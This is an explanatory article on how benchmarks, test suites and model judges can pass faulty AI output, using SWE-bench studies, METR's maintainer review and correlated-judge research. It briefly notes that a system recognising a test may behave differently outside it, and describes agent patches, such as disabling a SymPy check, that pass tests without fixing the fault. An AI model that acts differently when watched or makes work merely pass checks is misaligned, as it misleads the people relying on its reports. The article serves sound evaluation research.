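# How evaluation proxies and automated checks can conceal failures in AI systems

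## What are evaluation proxies, and why are they used in place of direct testing?

An evaluation proxy is a measurement that people use in place of direct testing of an AI system, because they expect the two to agree. For example, suppose users of an accounting program complain that it drops the last row when it exports a table. The maintainers pass the complaint to a coding agent, an AI system that reads and edits a project's files by itself. The agent rewrites a dozen lines, and the maintainers run the project's tests, which are small programs that call the code and compare the result with an expected answer. Some of these tests failed before the change because of the fault and should now pass. Others passed before and should still pass. Epoch AI, a research organisation, describes the same combination in the coding benchmark SWE-bench. Every test passes, and the maintainers must decide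 whether the agent has fixed the fault.

The maintainers cannot tell from the tests alone whether the fault has gone. The tests may export only a tidy ten-row table, while the program still loses the last row of any table that ends in a blank cell. The target of an evaluation is the property or outcome that the evaluators want to establish, here that the fault has gone. Direct testing means observing the target itself, with the real system, tasks and users, and judging it by the standard that applies in use. In this case, the maintainers would export the files that customers export and have someone who knows the accounts look at the results. The test suite is a proxy for that direct testing. It is also a check, an automated procedure that passes or flags an output. A law exam that professors mark by hand is a proxy for legal work but not a check, because it isn't automated. If the program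 still drops rows after passing the tests, it has a residual failure, which is one that remains in a system or output after it has passed its checks.

People rely heavily on proxies to judge AI systems, including benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Stanford HAI's policy brief *Validating Claims About AI* (2025) describes a shift in how benchmarks are used. Researchers long used them to compare methods, and treated a better score on the image-classification benchmark ImageNet as a sign of general progress. Now developers use them to rate individual models, and readers take the scores as a guide to real-world usefulness, often without enough evidence that the two are correlated. According to *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (Weidinger, Raji and colleagues, 2025), benchmark scores also inform model release decisions, marketing, procurement guidelines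 and public policy.

### What a proxy can replace

An evaluation needs a task, a grader, an environment, and a system to test. Evaluators can use a substitute for any of these.

Evaluators often use exam questions in place of a real task, such as scoring a language model on the bar exam instead of observing it do legal research, draft documents and advise clients. *Towards a Standard, Enterprise-Relevant Agentic AI Benchmark* (2025) quotes the researchers Narayanan and Kapoor on the problem with this: "It's not like a lawyer's job is to answer bar exam questions all day." Sometimes evaluators change the task for safety. In *Measuring with Proxies and Scenarios in AI Evaluation*, Gabriella Waters gives the example of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, which covers knowledge that borders on hazardous knowledge, correlates with it or is part of it. Evaluators can then estimate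 what a model knows without testing the dangerous capability itself.

A proxy usually replaces an expert grader. In the accounting case, the test suite replaces a maintainer who would read the new code and try it out. Many outputs, such as a summary of a patient's notes, have no answer that a program can verify. For these, evaluators often use a model judge, a language model that grades the outputs, commonly with a rubric that lists what an answer must contain to earn each score. Test suites and model judges are both forms of "automated evaluation". *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are ten governments and blocs, uses that term only for scoring without direct human judgement of each item.

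To test how its customer-service agent handles angry customers, a company can keep the task and grader unchanged but simulate the setting. A second language model can play the customer, and the agent can work with a copy of the bookings database, where a mistaken refund costs nothing. Many evaluations leave out the user altogether. Weidinger and colleagues cite a count from December 2023 in which fewer than 6% of generative AI evaluations considered how people interact with the system. Evaluations may also use a single typed prompt in place of a long conversation. According to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, Anthropic argued in a November 2026 paper that single-prompt tests may not show how models behave in real situations.

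Finally, evaluators can test a system that resembles the one they care about but can do less damage. *Proxy Validation and Verification for Critical AI Systems* (Laplante, DeFranco and colleagues, 2024) suggests a robot vacuum as a possible substitute for an autonomous vehicle. A milder form of substitution occurs when outsiders test an AI model before its release. OpenAI wrote in its answers to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025) that outside assessors of its o3 model received early checkpoints, which are snapshots of an unfinished model, as well as the final launch candidates. Tests on an early checkpoint measure a model similar, but not identical, to the one the public later uses.

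Most evaluations make more than one of these substitutions. The maintainers of the accounting program used a real complaint as the task, but they replaced the expert with tests and the customers' computers with their own. A multiple-choice virology exam marked by a script changes the task, the grader and the surroundings. Each substitution can also go wrong on its own. Evaluators learn little from a faultless grader if the exam covers the wrong material, or from realistic tasks if the grader can't recognise a bad answer.

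### Why evaluators use proxies

Often the outcome that evaluators care about lies too far in the future to measure directly. Medical researchers who cannot wait years to learn how patients fare use surrogate endpoints, which are earlier signs that they expect to track the eventual outcome. Waters applies this idea to an AI diagnostic tool, where evaluators might study how the tool changes doctors' decisions and treat that as an indicator of later benefits to patients. An unreleased model has no ordinary users to observe, so any evidence gathered before its release has to come from a proxy of some kind.

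Other direct tests are too dangerous to run. Nobody can responsibly test whether a model helps a novice make a biological weapon by letting the novice make one. Older industries faced the same problem, and Weidinger and colleagues point to engineers who test aeroplanes in simulation and drug developers who must complete staged pre-clinical tests before they expose vulnerable patients. In both fields, early tests also make faults cheaper to correct. Here the proxy has an advantage over direct testing, because a test that waits for the harm to occur comes too late to be of much use.

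Automated checks are also quicker and cheaper than expert review. A specialist may need an hour to judge an answer that a check handles in seconds, and a check can run again after every change to the system. The International Network gives scale and consistency as the main attractions of automated evaluation, because one procedure can grade a very large number of answers and apply the same criteria to different models. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, published by the US standards agency NIST in January 2026, similarly says that automated benchmarks may be particularly useful to organisations that are short of time, expertise or resources, though they cannot meet every evaluation objective.

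Proxies can still be expensive. Weidinger and colleagues report that running HELM, a Stanford benchmark suite, on 30 models in 2022 cost $38,000 in fees for the commercial models and used 20,000 hours of processor time for the open ones, whereas researchers could run older language benchmarks on a laptop within a few hours. Costs can rise further as a proxy gets closer to its target. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, from July 2026, describes a request to the evaluation company EquiStamp for a harder version of a cybersecurity benchmark that would require models to find and exploit serious, unpublished software flaws. The company's chief executive said that to build it responsibly, his team would have to buy information about such flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 each, in competition with the Russian and North Korean governments.

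Short deadlines also encourage the use of proxies. Some testers told Axios that they now get far less time with a model before its release, in some cases days instead of weeks. They often share a single connection to the model with other testers and quickly reach its usage cap, so they don't have time for large or thorough evaluations. These accounts are anonymous and give no counts, but NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) gives firmer figures for one model. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, disclosed that OpenAI had agreed to give it five business days with GPT-6 Astra before the public release. SecureBio narrowed its assessment to fit, then received only four. AEF-1, a voluntary standard on working conditions for outside evaluators, says that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research,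 which studies the capabilities of AI systems, told NPR that outside evaluators often get just 10 to 14 days' notice. Four days may be enough to test a model on a ready-made set of questions, but it is hardly enough to recruit volunteers and watch them work with the model.

Evaluators sometimes get no access to a model before its release. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that usually tests models before release, did not receive Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 before its launch in September 2026, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026), although it did test GPT-6 Astra. Other evaluators are getting more access. In November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, one of which, Apollo Research, is to have a team of six working inside the company for four months. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed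 the agreements but argued that they fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive had promised in September. With more time and better access, evaluators could rely less on proxies, but they would still have no real users to observe before release and no safe way to observe a catastrophe.

Convenience can also change what evaluators choose to measure. The International Network warns that automating grading favours properties that a machine can score easily over the property evaluators actually want to measure. It therefore advises evaluators to treat automation as an explicit design choice.

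### The two ways a check can be wrong

A check can pass a failing output (a false pass) or flag a sound one (a false alarm). Suppose an AI system produces 1,000 outputs, such as code changes, and 100 of them are failing. The check flags 80% of the failing outputs and 5% of the sound ones.

| | Check passes the output | Check flags the output | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output is failing | 20 (false passes) | 80 | 100 |
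| Output is sound | 855 | 45 (false alarms) | 900 |
| Total | 875 | 125 | 1,000 |

The detection rate, d, is the share of truly failing outputs that the check flags. The first row shows that it flags 80 of 100, so d is 80%. The false-alarm rate, a, is the share of sound outputs that the check flags. The second row shows that it flags 45 of 900, so a is 5%. Both rates are calculated along the rows and are easy to confuse with shares calculated down the columns. Of the 125 outputs that the check flags, 45 are sound, or 36%. This share is much higher than the false-alarm rate because sound outputs outnumber failing ones nine to one. Of the 875 outputs that pass, 20 are failing, or about 2.3%.

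A single accuracy figure hides most of this. The check in the table classifies 935 of 1,000 outputs correctly, but a check that passed everything would classify 900 correctly and catch no failures. The share of flagged outputs also differs from the failure rate. This check flags 12.5% of the outputs when 10% are failing, so it overstates the failure rate while still missing 20 failures. Which error matters more depends on the use. Twenty bad code changes in a hospital's dosing software would worry most people more than 45 needless reviews, while a team that sorts through thousands of security warnings a day may find the false alarms a bigger problem.

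Someone who runs only the check sees the bottom row of the table, 875 passes and 125 flags. To fill in the rest, evaluators need a reference standard, the judgement or outcome they treat as correct when assessing a proxy. This is usually expert review or the result when the output is used. Evaluators rarely have it for every output, so they apply both the check and the reference standard to a smaller calibration set and estimate d and a from that.

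The table also depends on the assumption that "failing" refers to the right property. This is a question of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what it is said to measure. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) traces the idea to a 1955 paper by the psychologists Cronbach and Meehl and applies it to mathematics. Someone who wants a model to file taxes or price insurance cares whether it can do mathematics, and a benchmark score matters only as far as it reflects that ability. Safety and robustness are just as abstract, and for these *Measuring what Matters* (2025) calls for "measures that represent what matters to the phenomenon".

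Validity in this sense depends on the claim as much as on the test. In Stanford HAI's example, an arithmetic test can support the claim that a model will work as a calculator, but the same score gives very little support to the claim that the model is intelligent.

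## How can a failure remain after every check has passed?

Suppose a pharmacy chain builds an AI assistant to answer customers' questions about medicines. Before launch, staff write 500 test questions, and a model judge compares each answer with the medicine's leaflet. All 500 answers pass, but the assistant may still give some customers bad advice. The fault can lie in the questions, the judge, the material the judge received, the way staff added up the results, or something that changed after the test.

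### Tests that never bring out the failure

Each of the staff's questions names one medicine and spells it correctly. Real customers misspell names and ask whether they can take three things together. If the assistant makes mistakes only on combinations, the 500 questions can't reveal them, however carefully anyone grades the answers. In *Measurement to Meaning*, Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) treat this as a question of content validity, meaning whether an evaluation covers all the relevant cases.

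A test can also contain the right kind of case but too few of them. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) had AI coding agents write 69 versions of a missile-defence program from a single specification. The researchers screened the programs on 200 random inputs, then ran the 48 that passed on a million more. Of those 48, 21 failed at least once, including 18 that failed on between 100 and 1,000 inputs. A program that fails on 400 inputs in a million has only about an 8% chance of failing at all in a screen of 200.

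Other tests measure a property close to the one that matters. The pharmacy's judge compares answers with the leaflet, but an answer can match the leaflet word for word and still leave a customer unsure whether to take the tablet tonight. Line coverage, the share of a program's lines that its tests run, has the same problem. Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, asked five language models to write tests for faulty programs, after removing the faults that were easiest to expose. The tests caught about 25% of the faults when a model worked from the task description alone, and about 14% when the faulty program was already in the conversation as the model's own work. Average line coverage was between 95% and 99% in both cases, so coverage alone couldn't have shown which tests were better. To expose a fault, a test must run the faulty line and also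 compare the result with the right answer. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) notes that a test with a wrong expectation passes on the faulty code and covers it, so anyone who rates tests by passing and coverage will rate it highly.

### Failures that get past a check

A check can pass a wrong answer even when the test question is good. For example, an assistant might tell a customer to take a tablet every four hours when the leaflet specifies every six, and the judge might pass the answer despite having both texts. Test suites can also pass faulty code. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (2026) describes a faulty program that compared a piece of text with an object of another type, which in Java always gives "false". A language model treated that result as the intended behaviour and wrote a test that required it.

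Someone who relies on the outputs that pass a check needs to know the failure rate among those outputs. Let f be the true failure rate, d the detection rate and a the false-alarm rate. A share f of all outputs is failing, and the check passes 1 − d of them, so false passes make up f(1 − d) of the total. A share 1 − f is sound, and the check passes 1 − a of them, which adds (1 − f)(1 − a). The failure rate among passed outputs is therefore:

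f(1 − d) / [f(1 − d) + (1 − f)(1 − a)]

In the earlier table of 1,000 outputs, f is 10%, d is 80% and a is 5%. The formula therefore gives 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.855), or 2.3%, which matches the 20 failures among 875 passed outputs.

A check may also pass a failure because the evidence never reached it. Suppose a customer mentions in her first message that she takes a blood thinner, but the chain's software sends the judge only her last question and the reply. The reply would be safe for most people but is dangerous for her. Missing evidence lowers the detection rate just as a careless judge would, but a more capable judge given the same input still could not find the mistake. *Does the Judge See What the Evaluation Requires?* (Xia, Lu and colleagues, 2026) found that one evaluation's software had left 53 of 60 steps blank in the records it prepared for a model judge.

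### Why a second check may add little

How much a second check helps depends on whether it misses the same failures as the first. Suppose the team runs a second check, with the same detection and false-alarm rates, on the 875 outputs that passed the first, and accepts only those that pass both. If its misses are independent of the first check's, it catches 16 of the 20 remaining failures. If it misses the same failures, it catches none of them. In that case, the failure rate among accepted outputs can even rise, from 2.3% to 2.4%, if the second check's false alarms fall on different outputs from the first's and so remove another 43 sound outputs.

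A detection rate of 80% could mean that a check has an 80% chance of catching any given failure, or that it catches every failure of most kinds and none of one kind. The second case can easily arise by accident. Suppose the 20 answers the first judge missed all rely on a dose limit that the regulator has since lowered, and the old limit appears throughout the web pages both judges were trained on. The second judge will then pass the same 20 answers.

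Most pairs of checks are partly correlated in which failures they miss. The correlation, ρ, is 0 when a miss by one check gives no information about whether the other will miss, and 1 when both miss exactly the same failures. If both checks have the same detection rate, d, the share of failures that get past both is (1 − d)² + ρd(1 − d). When each check detects 80% of failures, both miss 4 in 100 if ρ is 0, about 7 if it is 0.21 and about 13 if it is 0.56.

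Those last two values come from *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), which measured how often model judges make the same mistakes. The judges chose the better of two responses, and the researchers compared their choices with a benchmark's labels. For ten judges built from five small open-weight models, the average correlation between errors was 0.21. For GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which were right 91% to 93% of the time, the average was 0.56. These three judges made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The study counted all wrong choices, not only missed failures, so putting its correlations into the formula gives an illustration rather than a prediction.

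Using judges from different companies doesn't solve the problem. Hossain and colleagues found that errors were about as correlated between leading models from different companies (0.42) as between three of Google's Gemini models (0.40). Wrong labels in the benchmark may inflate these figures, because every judge that gets a mislabeled item right is counted as making the same error. When the researchers changed up to 10% of the labels at random, the correlation for the ten weaker judges barely moved. But for judges that are wrong only 8% of the time, a few bad labels could account for a good part of the apparent overlap.

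*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with the third expected by chance. The overlap was larger for models from the same company and for more accurate models. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable.

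Comparing models with random choice can overstate how much their failures are linked, because one wrong option is often more tempting than the others. Tieman and Markou corrected for this in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) by comparing each pair of models with how often other models chose the same wrong answer to the same question. Across 38 models and ten benchmarks, pairs still failed together more often than chance would predict.

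#### Panels of judges

Evaluators often ask several models and take the majority answer. If n judges have an average error correlation of ρ, they provide about as much information as n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ] independent judges. The ten open-weight judges are equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine judges from seven model families on whether one sentence follows from another, and found they were equivalent to 2.2. At the correlation measured in that study, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to no more than about 2.6.

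Unanimous agreement was also weaker evidence than it looks. All nine of Kohli's judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. The nine gave the same answer on 319 items, and that answer was wrong on 29 of them. The 1,000 items are harder than most because Kohli deliberately included many on which human annotators disagree.

A majority vote among models can be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of questions, but the models that got a question wrong tended to choose the same wrong option and sometimes outvoted the models that got it right.

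A panel with a higher effective number of judges can still be less accurate if its members make more mistakes. In the study by Hossain and colleagues, the three leading models were equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges, yet their majority vote was right 93.3% of the time. Adding three Gemini models and five small open-weight models raised the effective number to 3.8 but lowered the accuracy to 91.5%.

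#### Shared specifications and shared context

Checks can miss the same failure even when different people or models build them. In 1986, Knight and Leveson asked 27 programmers at two universities to write the same program separately, and found that the programs failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would predict. Ron and colleagues repeated the experiment with coding agents. On 429 of the million inputs, at least two of the 48 programs failed, compared with about 115 expected if the failures were independent. Many agents computed the circle that passes through three points when the specification required the smallest circle that contains them. Other failures came from an ambiguous passage about angles. Xia and colleagues found a shared omission in two checking programs written separately from the same plan. Both checked that every request to a tool had a result, but neither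 checked that every result had a request.

In the experiment by Konstantinou and colleagues, models caught more faults when they wrote tests in a fresh session, without the faulty program in view. A team can therefore keep the same model and make its check more independent by giving it the original task but not the work it is testing.

It is less clear whether stronger models always share more of their errors. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve models write programs for 224 problems, and the stronger models' failures were more distinct from those of the others. Programs can go wrong in many more ways than answers to multiple-choice questions, which may partly explain why the results differ between the two kinds of task. Even so, a vote among five programs raised reliability only from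 88% to 91%, which is 44% of the gain expected if the programs had failed independently. When all five programs came from one model, the vote achieved only 24% of the expected gain.

Correlated checks can still be useful. When Ron and colleagues took a majority vote within every possible group of three programs, the average number of failures per million inputs fell from 387 to 131. Choosing dissimilar models may help further. Tieman and Markou estimated similarity from how well two models' answers to open-ended prompts compress together. The excess of shared failures was 48% lower among the most dissimilar pairs than among the most similar, but they didn't test whether a panel chosen this way makes better decisions.

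### Failures that an average hides

Suppose the pharmacy's judge now makes no mistakes. About 5% of customers' questions are about children, and the assistant fails on 60% of those and 2% of the rest. In 1,000 questions, it gives 30 bad answers to the 50 about children and 19 to the other 950. That makes 49 failures and a pass rate of 95.1%. An assistant that failed on 4.9% of every kind of question would get the same score, even though it would give parents far fewer bad answers about their children.

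The average can also improve while the worst category gets worse. If the developers halve the failure rate on ordinary questions to 1% and the rate on questions about children rises to 70%, the overall pass rate goes up to about 95.6%.

Benchmarks have the same weakness. *The Flaw of Averages* (2025) examined 19 of them and found that models perform much more evenly across subject areas on some than on others. The more uneven benchmarks are more likely to overstate a model's broad competence. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) found that in 29.5% of pairs of models, the model that did better on science questions did worse on questions about art and sports, so the model with the higher total score is often the worse choice for a particular use. Separate scores for each group would expose the problem, but only if someone has thought of the group and collected enough cases from it. A test of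 100 typical questions would include only about five on children.

### Changes after the test

Evaluators validate a proxy for a particular system and use, and both can change. The pharmacy may add a telephone service, so that the assistant now works from imperfect transcripts of speech. The supplier may replace the underlying model, or a regulator may revise a dose. The old pass rate was then measured under conditions that no longer hold. Developers can also change the system themselves by training it to pass the check. A system that recognises a test may also behave differently outside it.

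The risk of a failure passing a check can grow even when the check works as well as before. For example, if a check catches 80% of failures and wrongly flags 5% of correct answers, replacing a model that fails on 10% of questions with one that fails on 30% raises the failure rate among passed answers from 2.3% to 8.3%.

A check may also be less accurate on new material. The three leading judges tested by Hossain and colleagues were right 92% of the time on average on a general benchmark, but 71% of the time on PKU-SafeRLHF, a set of comparisons about safety. An evaluator who calibrated them on the general benchmark would expect about 8% of their verdicts on the safety comparisons to be wrong, when the actual figure was about 29%.

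### What a better grader can fix

A better grader helps when the check receives both the wrong answer and the evidence against it. It would catch the four-hour dose that the pharmacy's judge passed. If the software drops part of the conversation, the staff have to repair the software first, and their existing judge may then be good enough. If the judge shares the model's blind spot, they need a grader with a different source of knowledge, such as a pharmacist or a program that looks up the current dose limit. Another model with much the same training may not provide that.

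A grader can find failures only on questions included in the test. To learn how the assistant handles combinations of medicines or telephone calls, the staff need new test cases, preferably taken from real customer questions. For the failures on children's doses, they need more cases of that kind and a separate score. When a check measures a property close to the intended one, the remedy may be better grading or new evidence. A better rubric can help the judge assess whether existing answers are clear, but to learn whether customers take the right dose, the staff have to collect evidence about what customers do after reading the answer.

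## Does passing automated tests show that an agent's work is correct?

Passing automated tests makes it more likely that an agent's work is correct, but doesn't prove it. In software, researchers can measure how often passing code is wrong by running the same code against better tests or asking its maintainers to judge it. Much of this research uses SWE-bench, whose tasks come from problems that the developers of 12 open-source Python projects have already solved.

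### How SWE-bench grades a code change

Each task begins with an issue, a user's report of a fault or request for a feature on the code-hosting site GitHub. The agent receives the issue's text and the project's code as it stood before the developers dealt with the issue, but not the tests. When the agent finishes, the benchmark's software applies its change and runs the same two kinds of tests as in the accounting example, those that should start to pass and those that should still pass. The agent solves the task only if all of these tests pass, as OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains.

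The full SWE-bench benchmark has 2,294 tasks. Many published scores use SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 tasks that OpenAI released in 2024. Software engineers had reviewed 1,699 of the original tasks, with three engineers reviewing each one, and removed those with vague descriptions or unfair tests.

The tests that decide whether an issue is fixed come from the developers' own solution. Developers tend to test for the mistakes they might have made themselves, while an agent may solve the problem differently and go wrong somewhere else. This happened with seaborn, a Python library for drawing charts. Its PolyFit function fits a curve to a set of points, each with an x and a y value, and an issue asked for it to cope with missing values. Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *UTBoost*, describe the change that an IBM coding agent wrote:

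1. The agent's code removes the missing values from the list of x values, and separately from the list of y values.
2. It then compares the lengths of the two lists and stops with an error if they differ.
3. The benchmark's test uses data with values missing from both x and y. The shortened lists have the same length, so the function runs and the test passes.
4. Suppose a user has five points, and the third lacks only its x value. Four x values and five y values remain, so the function stops with an error.

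The issue asked for a function that handles missing data, but the agent's version removes missing values from the x and y lists separately, so it fails when only one list has a missing value. A sound fix would drop the whole point whenever either value is missing. The agent's code could also mismatch values without any error message. If the second point lacks its x value and the fourth lacks its y value, the lists end up the same length, but some x values are paired with the y values of other points. Yu and colleagues added a test in which only x has a missing value, and the developers' fix passes it while the agent's change fails.

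### What better tests find

To find more cases like this, Yu and colleagues used the language model GPT-4o to write extra tests for SWE-bench tasks. They ran each test on the developers' fix and on the agents' changes that had already passed. Where the results differed, two of the researchers examined the code by hand. They found 26 tasks in SWE-bench Verified with inadequate tests. Agents had submitted 584 passing changes for those tasks, and 92 of them (15.7%) were wrong. In SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 tasks, 23 had inadequate tests, and 170 of 599 passing changes (28.4%) were wrong. These rates apply only to tasks with known weaknesses, so they are not estimates for all passing changes. The counts of wrong changes are minimums, because the new tests may not have exposed every error.

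The researchers found a second fault in the software that reads the test results. When the record of a test ran over two lines, the software sometimes read a descriptive comment as the test's name and lost the result. Correcting both faults lowered the leading agent's score on SWE-bench Verified from 55.0% to 53.6% and the second-placed agent's from 54.2% to 53.6%, and 11 of 45 places in the ranking changed. A correction of one or two points hardly alters the general picture of what agents can do, but it can change which product a buyer sees ranked first.

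Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, examined 877 passing changes that three agents had written for SWE-bench Verified. SWE-bench runs only the test files that the developers edited as part of their fix. The researchers first ran all of each project's tests, and 7.8% of the passing changes failed at least one test that the developers' fix passes. One agent had to make the web framework Django save session data in an older format. Its change passed the benchmark but failed a test in another file for the existing function that reads that format. Benchmark designers can prevent this kind of false pass by running the whole test suite.

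A project's own test suite also has gaps, so Wang and colleagues had a language model write tests meant to pass on either the agent's change or the developers' fix and fail on the other. These tests showed that 29.6% of the passing changes behave differently from the developers' fix in at least one case. Two correct programs may treat a meaningless input differently, so the researchers inspected 77 of these changes by hand. They judged 22 (28.6%) certainly wrong and 4 correct, and couldn't decide on the other 51 because the issue didn't specify what the program should do.

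One of the wrong changes was to SymPy, a mathematics library. In one mode, the library reported an error about imaginary coordinates when a user had entered ordinary ones. The agent's change turned off the check in that mode. This removed the false error, but the library now also accepts imaginary coordinates, which it should reject.

Wang and colleagues estimate that about 11% of all passing changes are wrong, which inflates the three agents' scores by 6.4 points on average. That estimate counts none of the undecided changes as wrong, and counting all of them as wrong would raise it to about 31%. Better tests can't narrow this range much, because someone first has to decide what the program should do.

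### What maintainers accept

A project's maintainers are the natural people to judge whether a change is correct. In March 2026, METR, a research organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, published a study in which four maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written changes covering 95 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Two of the reviewers maintained the machine-learning library scikit-learn, one the documentation tool Sphinx and one the testing tool pytest. The changes came from five models, ranging from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The main comparison uses the changes that had passed the tests, which total 265 when METR's counts for each model are added up.

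The maintainers reviewed the changes on GitHub, as they normally would, and accepted each one or asked for revisions. METR didn't tell them whether a person or a model had written each change. They couldn't run the project's usual automatic checks on old versions of the code, so METR told them that the changes had passed a set of tests. METR also asked them to overlook missing tests for the new code, which made the agents' changes easier to accept.

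METR included 47 human-written changes that the projects had previously accepted, to measure how often reviewers reject good work. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them this time.

Averaged over the five models, the test pass rate was 34.9 percentage points higher than the rate at which maintainers accepted the work. METR assumed that maintainers would reject any change that failed the tests. To allow for inconsistent reviewing, it divided the acceptance rate by 0.68, so that a model whose work was accepted as often as the human-written changes would score 100%. This reduced the gap to 24.2 points, with a standard error of 2.7. The two gaps imply that about 58% of the models' attempts passed the tests and that maintainers accepted about 23%, or 33% after the adjustment. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the changes that pass, even after this adjustment.

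The adjusted gap was 18.3 points for scikit-learn, 23.3 for Sphinx and 43.1 for pytest. Sphinx and pytest each had a single reviewer, so the difference between them may reflect the reviewers' standards as much as the projects.

#### Does the adjustment hold up?

Dividing by 0.68 is reasonable only under certain assumptions about the reviewers. Let s be the share of test-passing AI changes that are good enough to accept. Let g be the chance that a maintainer accepts a good change, and b the chance that a maintainer accepts a bad one. The share of changes that maintainers accept, m, is then:

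m = s × g + (1 − s) × b

METR's adjustment is equivalent to setting b to zero and g to 0.68, which gives s = m / 0.68. Maintainers accepted about 39% of the AI changes that had passed the tests, so s is about 58%.

Setting g to 0.68 assumes that maintainers treat good AI work and good human work alike. METR concedes that maintainers may have guessed which changes were AI-written, since AI-written code has recognisable patterns and the human-written changes were already part of the projects. If maintainers accepted only half of the good AI changes, s would be 79% and the gap would shrink from 24 points to about 12.

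Setting b to zero assumes that maintainers never accept a bad change. They read the code without running the usual checks, so they probably missed some faults. If they accepted one bad change in ten, s would fall to 51% and the gap would grow to about 28 points.

The baseline is also uncertain because it comes from only 47 changes. The true acceptance rate could plausibly be between 55% and 81%, which corresponds to gaps of about 16 to 30 points. METR's standard error leaves out this uncertainty. A gap remains under each of these alternatives, but its size is much less certain than "24.2, plus or minus 2.7" suggests.

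#### Faults and matters of style

A maintainer may reject a change because it doesn't work or because it is hard to read. METR asked for the main reason for each rejection and offered three categories: the change failed to resolve the issue, it broke other code, or its quality was poor, for example because it was long-winded or ignored the project's conventions. Only the first two categories mean that the program does the wrong thing.

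The mix of reasons changed from model to model. Compared with its predecessor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced more changes that passed both the tests and the maintainers' review, but also more that passed the tests and were then found by maintainers to have core faults. Claude Opus 4 barely raised the acceptance rate, but it turned many test failures into changes that maintainers faulted only for quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mainly improved on quality, where GPT-5 was much weaker than the Anthropic models.

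METR's gap therefore doesn't measure the share of passing changes that malfunction. Wang and colleagues' estimate of 11% is closer to that share, though it comes from different agents and counts only proven errors. Someone who needs a script to run once may care only about malfunctions, but a project that expects to maintain the code for ten years has good reason to reject working code that nobody can follow.

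An earlier pilot, METR's *Research Update* from August 2025, also found that working code often needed further changes. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large projects and passed the developers' tests 38% of the time. METR staff reviewed 15 of its changes and judged none ready to accept. Only four of the 15 had passed the tests, so the pilot provides very little evidence about false passes. One had a fault in its core function, and all four lacked adequate tests for the new code. The reviewers estimated that the four would need an average of 26 more minutes of work each, compared with the average of 1.3 hours the original developers had spent on a task.

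METR cautions that the larger study doesn't establish a limit on what the models can do. Each agent had one attempt, whereas a human developer would normally read the reviewer's comments and try again, and better instructions might remove many of the complaints about quality. METR also studied only one benchmark, and its newest model dates from 2025. Test scores rose 9.6 points a year faster than acceptance by maintainers, but the standard error was 5.5 points. The difference was smaller and no longer statistically significant when METR kept only the models that had led the field at their release.

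The choice of grader greatly affects the "time horizon" that forecasters calculate from a model's scores. A time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, METR calculated about 50 minutes from the tests and about 8 minutes from the maintainers' decisions. Both figures are rough because SWE-bench tasks don't vary much in length.

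### Security fixes that only stop the crash

False passes are more dangerous in security work, where a team that believes it has fixed a vulnerability stops looking for it. Security bug reports often include a proof of concept, an input that triggers the bug and typically crashes the program. Many benchmarks rerun this input after the agent's change and count the bug as fixed if the program no longer crashes.

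Le, Shi and Xing (2026), in *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks*, collected 112 past security bugs from 84 projects to test that method. They graded each fix in four stages: the program had to build, survive ten runs of the proof of concept, pass the project's existing tests, and then pass the tests that the maintainers added with their own fix.

A bug in the programming language PHP shows how an incorrect fix can pass existing tests. PHP's range() function produces a list of values between two endpoints. It sometimes treated a pair of mixed inputs as text, and it crashed when given a number and an empty list. The maintainers corrected the faulty comparison. A more defensive fix adds a check where the crash used to occur and throws an error unless both inputs are text. Both fixes stop the crash and pass PHP's existing tests. Only the maintainers' new test reveals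 that the defensive fix rejects a number paired with a numeral stored as text, such as 9.9 and '0', which PHP is supposed to accept.

According to Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability patching has a grading problem*, the newest of the three Claude models in the study stopped the crash in about 90% of cases but passed the maintainers' stricter tests in only about 61%, so about a third of the fixes that stopped the crash failed those tests.

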